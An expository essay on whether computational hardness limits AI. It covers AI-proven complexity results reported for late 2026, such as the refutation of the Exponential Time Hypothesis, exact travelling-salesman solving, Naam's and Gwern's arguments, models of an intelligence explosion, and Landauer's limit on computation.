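These limits hold for any intelligence that learns only whether each guess is right or wrong. Few searches are like this. A thief guessing passwords can start with common ones, and a program looking for values that make a logical formula true can read the formula. Nobody has proved how much reading the formula can help, which is essentially the P versus NP question.

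### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

Fortnow is confident that P and NP are different. He finds it implausible that an efficient algorithm could always find a solution in a mostly unstructured search space. But a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights. In December 2026, he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there are no good approaches to the problem, and compared using language models on it to having many cavemen try to reach the moon. He doesn't expect people or machines to find a proof in his lifetime.

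Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, took the opposite view a week earlier, when he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Two results from that week had impressed him because they were lower bounds, which are proofs that every method of a given kind must take at least a certain number of steps.

One conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, each is a sum of products, with one product for every way to pick n entries so that each row and column contains exactly one. The determinant's minus signs allow it to be calculated in polynomial time, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no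 polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent. Researchers write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and long regarded it as an easier problem to tackle before P ≠ NP.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both arguments end with diagonalization, the trick behind Turing's theorem and the time hierarchy theorem. Under Anthropic's bound, computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, this would be n² operations at n = 2^8, n⁴ at n = 2^64 and n⁸ at n = 2^512. The power of n grows without limit, so no polynomial number of operations is enough, but it grows slowly and the bound is far below 2^n.

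In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called this the most important complexity result of the year but argued that it leaves P versus NP far out of reach. Methods that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs. For example, deciding whether any inputs make a simple logical formula true is NP-complete, but it is easy to test whether an algebraic calculation of the kind in Valiant's conjecture ever gives anything other than zero, by putting in random numbers and looking at the result.

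The other result was about multiplying two n × n matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen showed that fewer are enough, and many researchers came to believe that the power could be reduced to 2. It can't go lower, because the answer has n² entries. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving any power above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

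I would not put much weight on either forecast, and neither man claims to have calculated his.

 

Fortnow admitted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and had not imagined that it would find the proofs itself within five years. A reader of his December post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect expressing confidence about what people could do in centuries. Aaronson describes a feeling and names no method that would work.

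Researchers disagree about when a proof will come, but hardly at all about whether P ≠ NP is true. Aaronson's confidence in it has stayed between 95% and 97% throughout the autumn. A proof would rule out only polynomial-time methods, which is less than people often assume. A method that took n^(log n) steps could still exist. For a problem of size 100, that is about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a fast computer can manage, whereas a method that took 2^n steps would need about 10^30. Arguing that hard searches take exponential time requires a stronger conjecture.

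### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that stronger conjecture in 1999, building on their work with Francis Zane. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition lists requirements for up to three variables, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and at least one of them must be met.

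Trying every combination of values for the n variables in a 3-SAT problem takes 2^n tries. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps. Later methods lowered the base to around 1.31. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1, because there is a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

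A companion conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, allows longer conditions, with up to k variables each. If it is true, the minimum number of steps approaches 2^n as k increases, so trying every assignment is nearly optimal.

Researchers have used the two hypotheses to derive many other limits. For example, if ETH is true, finding a group of k mutual friends among n people takes roughly n^k steps, about as many as checking every group. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in strong assumptions like these, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

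On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved ETH false, and Anthropic released its own refutation the next day. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

where the O stands for an unknown constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c someone proposes, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which is exactly what ETH forbade. The algorithm also works for conditions of any fixed length, so the strong hypothesis is false too, and it counts the solutions as well as detecting whether there are any.

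Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but the bound is still subexponential and so refutes ETH. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into understanding. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose conjecture it had refuted, to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

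Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a short, simpler version of the argument. Kintali's begins with sparsification, a way of splitting a formula into a manageable number of formulas with few conditions each, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had themselves developed. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages. By their own account, quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out ideas, but the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. The existence of such a short proof suggests that the conjecture lasted 27 years partly because few people seriously tried to refute it.

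### How much faster is the new algorithm?

The saving appears very slowly as n grows. The table below gives the fraction log log n / √(log n), with logarithms in base 2. If the unknown constant is 1, a value of 1 corresponds to exhaustive search.

| Number of variables, n | log n | log log n | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^16 (65,536) | 16 | 4 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) | 64 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
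| 2^1024 (about 2 × 10^308) | 1,024 | 10 | 10/32 = 0.31 |

The 1985 method has a fraction of 0.69 at every size. On these assumptions, the new algorithm would overtake it only at about 2^85 variables, far more than any computer could store.

The actual algorithm does worse than this, because on every input that any computer could hold, it is exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which the algorithm first does anything other than try every combination. For the version in the main text, that size is 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about three billion digits. For the version in an appendix, which achieves the bound quoted above, it is 2^131071 variables and clauses (the technical name for the conditions). That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has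 about 80.

A later version might have much lower thresholds, since nobody designed this one to be practical. But Fortnow predicts that no version will beat the method today's practical solvers use.

The result also does not carry over to every NP-hard problem. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum, the problem of finding numbers on a list that add up to a given total. Both can be translated into 3-SAT, but with too many variables. A natural translation of a tour through 50 cities uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a place in the order, or 2,500 in all. A modest saving on 2^2,500 combinations is useless when a direct method already solves the problem in roughly 2^50 steps. Getting subexponential methods for all of NP this way would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of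 n, even n^0.1, and OpenAI's exponent is not close to that.

The limits that researchers derived from ETH have lost their justification, but as Fortnow says, they may still be true. For example, finding k mutual friends may take about n^k steps for some reason other than ETH.

### Other barriers that fell or held

That autumn, AI systems settled several conjectures about how long computations take, including ETH. Bill Gasarch discusses two more in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Most experts believed that deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero (3SUM) takes essentially n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in a network (APSP) takes essentially n³. Anthropic's methods take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively.

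Another long-standing target was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about n log n steps. On 6 October OpenAI reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, according to Aaronson. On 24 November it found a method that reduces the power to 1/2 and proved that no method of the same general type (a circuit of linear operations) can do better. For subset sum, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method that takes 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with the usual 2^(n/2).

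These savings look different at realistic sizes. The last column ignores constant factors, which could easily cancel the gains:

| Problem | Old cost | New cost | Reduction in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.6% for a billion numbers |
| Shortest routes between all pairs | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% for a million places |
| Subset sum | 2^(n/2) | 2^(0.49n) | 50% for 100 numbers |
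| Fourier transform | n log n | about n√(log n) | 78% for a million data points |

Only the Fourier transform result could matter much in practice, and that depends on whether someone can turn it into software that outperforms existing programs, which engineers have optimized for decades.

Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan under constraints such as limited materials and working hours. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes how OpenAI settled what she calls the two big open problems in optimization. Polynomial-time methods for linear programming already existed, but their number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem had. OpenAI found one without this dependence.

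The other problem concerns the simplex method, which treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Hirsch asked whether a solid with n faces in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a solid that needs about 5% more. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough, and OpenAI proved that none is. So on some solids, the simplex method must take more than a polynomial number of steps from some starting corners, whatever rule it uses to choose edges. Within one week, AI produced both this result and a proof that another kind of method can be fast in the worst case.

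AI has also confirmed a major hardness conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had proved the conjecture, with a Lean certificate. Gasarch had believed in this conjecture, ETH, and the 3SUM and shortest-route conjectures, and he counted himself right on one of the four.

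In notes from about 2024, he wrote that he believed them because people had long tried and failed to find faster methods, and that he had little other evidence. For P ≠ NP he had a further reason, which he found more compelling: if it were false, every problem in NP would become easy, whereas only 15 to 20 problems were known to be linked to 3SUM in this way. People's failure to find faster methods turned out to be weak evidence that AI couldn't find them. Anyone who argued in 2025 that a superintelligence would need exponential time for 3-SAT was relying on a false statement. But the argument's practical conclusion still holds, because the algorithm that refutes the statement saves no time on any input that exists.

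### Factoring large numbers

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers whose product is part of a public key. Nobody has proved that this is hard. Factoring is in NP, but most experts doubt that it is NP-hard, so a fast factoring method could break RSA without showing that P = NP. The best known method for ordinary computers is already subexponential, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor in polynomial time.

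The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two people broke it in September 2026 with the help of AI coding agents. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines, without needing a new mathematical method.

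The usual formula for the best known method gives rough estimates of the computation needed to break longer keys. An 896-bit key takes about 7 times as much as an 829-bit key, and a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit key. Weis said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of graphics chips. A 2,048-bit key, the common minimum today, would take about a billion times as much computation as a 1,024-bit key, so better engineering alone is very unlikely to break it.

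A better algorithm might break encryption systems now in use, and no theorem rules one out. Aaronson expects that some of the algorithms AI finds will do so. In November he wrote that several reliable sources had made him virtually certain that AI companies were holding back at least one major result in this area, but that he was much less confident about what it was.

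## Do rising search costs keep AI close to human level?

A proof that a search problem is hard for every method applies to people as well as machines, so it does not show how far AI could get ahead of people. Some writers have argued that the lead would stay small. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam rejected the idea that an AI could quickly improve itself to a godlike level, arguing that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His main example was chemistry, where exact models of molecules with more than a few electrons were still out of reach, even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing when he wrote than in the 1950s.

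In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, similarly argued that people who can push back the boundary of what computers can solve would not run out of work, at least for now. His reason was that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers. But a problem that is hard for every algorithm is no easier for a mathematician. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, adds that chess and Go, which Myhrvold gives as examples of what AI does well, are hard in the same sense.

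### The argument in eight steps

Neither man set out the whole argument. Gwern filled in the gaps, roughly like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problem size is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
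5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
8. AI as a whole will therefore make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. Steps 4 and 5 are about what a small lead is worth, which is mostly a question about competition. Steps 1 to 3 are about computation, and programs that solve NP-hard problems every day provide plenty of evidence on them.

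### Are real tasks NP-hard?

The term "NP-hard" describes a family of problems with instances of every size, and it concerns how hard it is for one method to solve them all. Strictly speaking, then, no single task is NP-hard. A courier with forty parcels to deliver tomorrow has only one instance to solve, and a method can exploit regularities in the map, such as motorways and suburbs.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* applies this point to claims that a superintelligence could not build some advanced technology because the design problem is intractable. Theorists have usually proved NP-hardness only for an abstract modelling problem in its most general form. Anyone making such a claim must also show that building the technology requires solving that general problem, and the post says its author had never seen this done convincingly.

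Protein folding is a good example. Naam listed it among the problems that had stayed hard despite decades of computing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A typical chain has an enormous number of possible shapes, and finding the lowest-energy one is NP-hard in some simplified models that allow any sequence of amino acids. But many proteins in living cells fold within seconds. Evolution has kept chains that fold reliably, so the proteins biologists care about are far from the worst case.

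AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting these shapes, took advantage of such regularities. According to *Introductory Notes* (2026), which opens an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, AlphaFold learned from data instead of simulating the physics from first principles, and the team released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Learning this shortcut required the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins, which people had measured over several decades.

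### How large a problem can solvers handle?

Newspapers sometimes report that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the shortest route between 22 cities. This is roughly right for a program that checks every route, because there are about 2.6 × 10^19 of them and checking a billion a second would take about 800 years.

Serious solvers don't check every possible answer. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a computation that William Cook and three colleagues finished in March 2025. They found a round trip that takes just over 178 days to walk and proved that, given the walking times they used, no other order of stops would save even one second. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits, so they could not have checked each one.

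The researchers used two programs. LKH keeps improving a tour until it has a very good one, and Concorde proves that no tour can be shorter than a certain length. Concorde begins with an easier version of the problem, in which a salesman can send half of himself down each of two roads. The only requirement is that the fractions arriving at each city add up to one and so do the fractions leaving it. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Every real tour satisfies the requirement, so the best fractional answer is never longer than the shortest real tour.

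Concorde then adds restrictions that every real tour meets but the current answer does not. If six cities form two distant groups of three, for example, the first answer may consist of two separate loops. Concorde then requires at least two roads between the groups. Each restriction tends to raise the lower limit. When the limit reaches the length of the tour that LKH found, the program has proved that no shorter tour exists, without examining all the others one by one.

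The largest instance in the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* has 85,900 points and came from the design of a computer chip at Bell Laboratories. The Concorde solver solved it exactly in 2005 and 2006, which took the equivalent of about 136 years of work by a single processor of the time, according to the university's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. Step 2 is therefore wrong about the travelling salesman problem, unless an instance with 85,900 points counts as small.

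### Do all solvers stop at about the same size?

Step 3 would be reasonable if every agent had to use the same exponential method. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp described a method that always finds the shortest tour in about n² × 2^n steps, far fewer than checking every tour would take. At a billion steps a second, it could solve a 50-city problem in 136 years. Concorde solved an 85,900-city problem with about the same amount of computing. An agent that knew only the older method would be far behind one that had Concorde, even though both faced the same NP-hard problem on the same machines.

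The history of the travelling salesman problem shows the same thing. The University of Waterloo lists exact solutions for 49 cities in 1954, 318 in 1980 and 85,900 in 2006. If the difficulty had doubled with every extra city, a trillion times more computing would have raised the limit from 49 cities to only about 89. Almost all the rest of the increase came from better mathematics, helped by the fact that instances from maps and chip designs are far easier than the worst case. *On the empirical scaling of run-time for finding optimal solutions* (Hoos and Stützle, 2014) found that some of the most widely studied types of instance tend to be much easier than earlier theory and experiments had suggested.

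Even larger travelling salesman problems can be handled if the tour may be slightly longer than the shortest possible one. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 towns, villages and research stations. Gwern reports that the best tour found is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, and later improvements have lowered this bound to 0.0471%, or about 3,500 kilometres in a journey of 7.5 million. The University of Waterloo also reports a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible.

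### Other ways around a hard problem

Gwern's list of ways around rising search costs includes focusing on typical cases and accepting approximate answers. He also mentions that a widely believed conjecture about hardness, such as P ≠ NP, could be false. The more practical ways include the following.

**Specialization.** A narrower task can allow a faster method. Sorting items only by comparing pairs takes about n log n comparisons, or 20 million for a million items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can instead count how many there are of each mark, which takes one pass through the list. Planning programs also benefit from the structure of real plans. Gwern quotes one researcher whose planner translated a satellite-scheduling test into a logical formula with almost 20 million variables, then solved it in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice.

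**Randomness.** A standard test for whether a large number is prime uses a randomly chosen second number. If the large number is not prime, each run has at least a three-in-four chance of revealing this. After fifty runs, the chance of missing it is below one in 10^30, so a hardware fault is more likely. But most experts doubt that randomness makes NP-hard problems easy, so it is less important here than the other ways around search costs.

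A hard problem can sometimes be replaced with an easier one. If a warehouse robot can't find its way around as well as a person, its owner can stick barcodes to the floor for it to follow. An attacker who can't factor a key may be able to steal it, intercept the computer in the post, or read the message before it is encrypted. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has used many such methods, and concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

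Extra computing power helps most with approximate methods whose running time grows as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem. Much practical work relies on these methods. Better-written software and specialized chips can also make the same method run many times faster.

### What do the escapes cost?

A sceptic can reply that the travelling salesman problem is an unusually favourable case. Lecture slides hosted by NISS, a US statistics institute, describe it as the classic NP-hard problem but "not at all typical" of the rest, because programs have solved such large instances. Good solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, but on random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 conditions per variable, they can fail to prove that no solution exists even when there are only several hundred variables.

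Even within the travelling salesman problem, size is not a reliable guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* includes instances with 33,708 and 71,009 cities for which nobody has proved that the best known tour is the shortest. Both are smaller than the chip-design instance that Concorde solved in 2006. Shortening a tour by the last fraction of a percent can also be very slow. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known world tour by 44 metres, beating a record that had stood for more than four years.

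Approximation is useless where only an exact answer will do. A 128-bit encryption key with one wrong bit decrypts none of the message. Small errors can also add up, as a commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* objected. If a plan has 50 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works about 60% of the time. This is a serious problem for plans that can't be corrected along the way, but it is less serious when the agent can see what went wrong and try again, as people do in most long projects.

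Shortcuts that avoid long searches also take work to find. Cook stresses in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that the popular view of the problem as impossible ignores nearly 70 years of intense mathematical work. Without that work, solving the problem for 49 cities might still be impressive. Steps 1 to 3 fail as general claims, but a sceptic could still argue that shortcuts are hard to discover and get harder, so AI would run out of them soon after passing human level. Whether this is true depends on how AI research progresses when AI does it.

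### Naam's calculation about self-improvement

Naam asked what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew as the square of the mind's intelligence. In his original post, which Gwern quotes, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The figure apparently comes from assuming that the team has an intelligence of 1, the AI has an intelligence of 2, and a designer can handle a difficulty equal to its own intelligence. The AI can then handle a difficulty of 2, which corresponds to a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence.

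This can't be right, because on the same assumption the team could have built a mind of intelligence 1 at most. The team built one of intelligence 2, which has a difficulty of 2² = 4, so designers must be able to handle a difficulty of four times their own intelligence. The AI can then handle a difficulty of 8 and build a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83, about 40% above its own. The next designer gains 19%. The gains keep shrinking until intelligence levels off at 4, because a designer at that level can handle a difficulty of 16 and only reproduce its own intelligence. Naam gives these corrected figures in an updated post and says that intelligence tops out at an overall doubling, which is "Not a takeoff".

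In a second post, Naam extended the argument to other rates of difficulty and found that almost anything steeper than linear makes the growth level off. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power p, the final level in this model is 2^(p/(p−1)) times the team's:

| How difficulty grows with intelligence | Final level, as a multiple of the whole team |
| --- | --- |
| Power of 1.1 | 2,048 |
| Power of 1.5 | 8 |
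| Square | 4 |
| Cube | 2.8 |

Naam is right that none of these runs away to infinity, but AI could still level off well above human level. Even in the row for the square, the last AI is four times as capable as the entire organization that built the first one, so it would be a superintelligence. Gwern similarly objects that an intelligence explosion would matter because it ended above humanity, whether or not it could go on forever. Naam's better point is that the first AI smarter than a person would not be smarter than the many thousands of people who contributed to its software and chips. The model assumes that this gap has closed.

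### Could the AI just copy itself?

Gwern had a simpler objection to the 70% figure. An AI could easily copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent as the original, so it makes no sense for successors to get less intelligent.

The corrected figures avoid this absurdity, but the model still has each AI design its successor from nothing. Suppose instead that each AI starts with its own design and adds to it, while difficulty still grows as the square. The first AI has a design of difficulty 4 and can add 8, which makes 12, so its successor has an intelligence of √12, or 3.46. The two versions soon separate:

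| Generation | Each AI starts from nothing | Each AI starts from its own design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (built by the team) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 |

In the right-hand column, the gain per generation approaches 2, so growth is steady instead of explosive and has no ceiling. Both columns also assume that every generation gets the same time and the same computers. Gwern sees no reason for an AI to accept this, since it could use more computation on each step as the steps got harder.

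A further weakness is that nobody has a scale on which one mind is twice as intelligent as another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that difficulty grows as the square of intelligence therefore means little without a specified measure of intelligence.

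### When does research outrun rising difficulty?

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses a model that partly avoids this measurement problem by tracking efficiency. Let A be the amount of research that an AI can do on a given set of chips. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. The model comes from the economics of innovation:

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

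Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers achieve only about 1.6 times as much (2^0.7). The exponent β is above zero because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

When people do the research, L does not rise just because the AI has improved. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips C, then L equals C × A, and the equation becomes:

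growth in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A now both speeds up research and makes it harder, so the outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger. If they are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if β is larger, each takes more. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a forum essay, calls the last two cases a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle".

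The table shows what happens when λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a year:

| Value of β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 42 months | 20 years |

Even in the last row, where difficulty grows faster than research, efficiency rises a thousandfold in twenty years. A fizzle can therefore still produce large gains before further progress becomes negligible.

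The model simplifies by treating AI labour as a full substitute for human researchers, and it describes growth in the amount of research labour more than growth in intelligence. Ord points out that unlimited efficiency would not necessarily give an AI every ability, because it may perform poorly in fields where nobody has a clean way to check the answers. On the other hand, the model does not count the possibility that an AI uses its research time to become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

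### How fast can the loop go round?

Naam thought that corporations had already tested the feedback loop. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. The time for each doubling in performance stayed roughly constant.

The Intel case lacks one part of the loop, because faster chips did not make Intel's engineers think faster. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the engineers' work, so each doubling in computing speed also makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. In the model, computing speed therefore becomes infinite after four years.

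Ord's main addition is the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth can't reach infinity by then, however much each round adds. The increase can still be enormous. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, computing speed doubles 29 times in ten years, making it about 500 million times faster, assuming nothing else intervenes.

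The length of a generation depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better way of training it, and decades for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stay the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential once generation times stop falling, and then level off.

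Ord lists several ceilings at which this could happen:

| Ceiling | Why growth would stop there |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose a game that favours its opponent |
| Resources | The best possible design still has only so much matter and energy within reach |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
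| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program |
| Training data | Data may be lacking on many subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words |
| The starting system | The first AI may have limitations that make progress stall early |

No one knows how high any of these ceilings is. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well below the first of them, and that two explosions need not end at the same level. People who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes assume instead that growth would continue to the first ceiling, and then treat the resulting AI as practically omniscient.

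### Evidence on diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made a detailed case against explosive growth. He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources eventually run out. He also thought that large increases in computing had produced much smaller increases in ability, for example in chess. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a definite date, and Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call it a strong assumption that such growth would be sustained.

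The chess example is weak, for the reason Ord gives about Elo ratings. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is much stronger. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

But the growing difficulty of finding ideas is not enough to stop the feedback loop. In the model above, steady growth means that extra researchers only offset the extra difficulty. The ratio λ/β then equals the number of times output has doubled for each doubling of research effort. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio is around 5. Any ratio above 1 means that growth would accelerate if AI could do all the research and nothing else were scarce. Thorstad's point about slow parts is a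 stronger objection, because a new chip design has no effect until a factory can make it.

Algorithms can improve without a new factory. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the last decade. They also cite a higher estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) by Ho and colleagues. Over five years, a threefold annual gain cuts the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 243, and a sixfold gain cuts it by a factor of almost 8,000. Most of the progress came from many small improvements, and only a little from breakthroughs.

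Genewein and colleagues point out that, for a company with a fixed stock of chips, these gains have much the same effect as buying more. So far, rising difficulty has not stopped the search for better methods at or near human level.

It is harder to say whether AI could keep up this pace by itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from the available evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year and investment in computing 2.5-fold, so total computing has grown 3.75-fold a year. If research effort grew at the same rate, a rough calculation gives a ratio of 0.83 for a threefold annual gain in efficiency, which is below the threshold, and 1.36 for a sixfold gain, which is above it. Both ratios would be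 higher if research effort grew more slowly than computing.

The calculation also assumes that AI researchers can replace whatever drove progress in the past. If much of that was computing for experiments, a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips. William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely. The data are better now, but small errors in them can greatly change predicted growth near the threshold. As Ord notes, measurements over a limited period can't show whether an explosion is under way, because returns may improve or worsen later.

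Much of the risk remains whichever side of the threshold AI research falls on. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without it. Ord expects that this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, since safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

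## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

An AI that has run out of better algorithms can still get further by using more computation, but physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy, matter and space can support. These limits hold for any computer, including one designed by a superintelligence.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. For one bit, the minimum is

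heat ≥ kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, as Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, calculate.

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) why erasing a bit can produce heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information about the bit's original value must still exist somewhere. If the computer has not moved it to another bit, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

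Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's bound on the heat produced by erasing a bit. They used a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring traps, one representing 0 and the other 1. To erase the bit, they moved the particle into a chosen trap, whichever trap it started in. Slower erasure produced less heat, and the average heat levelled off at Landauer's bound.

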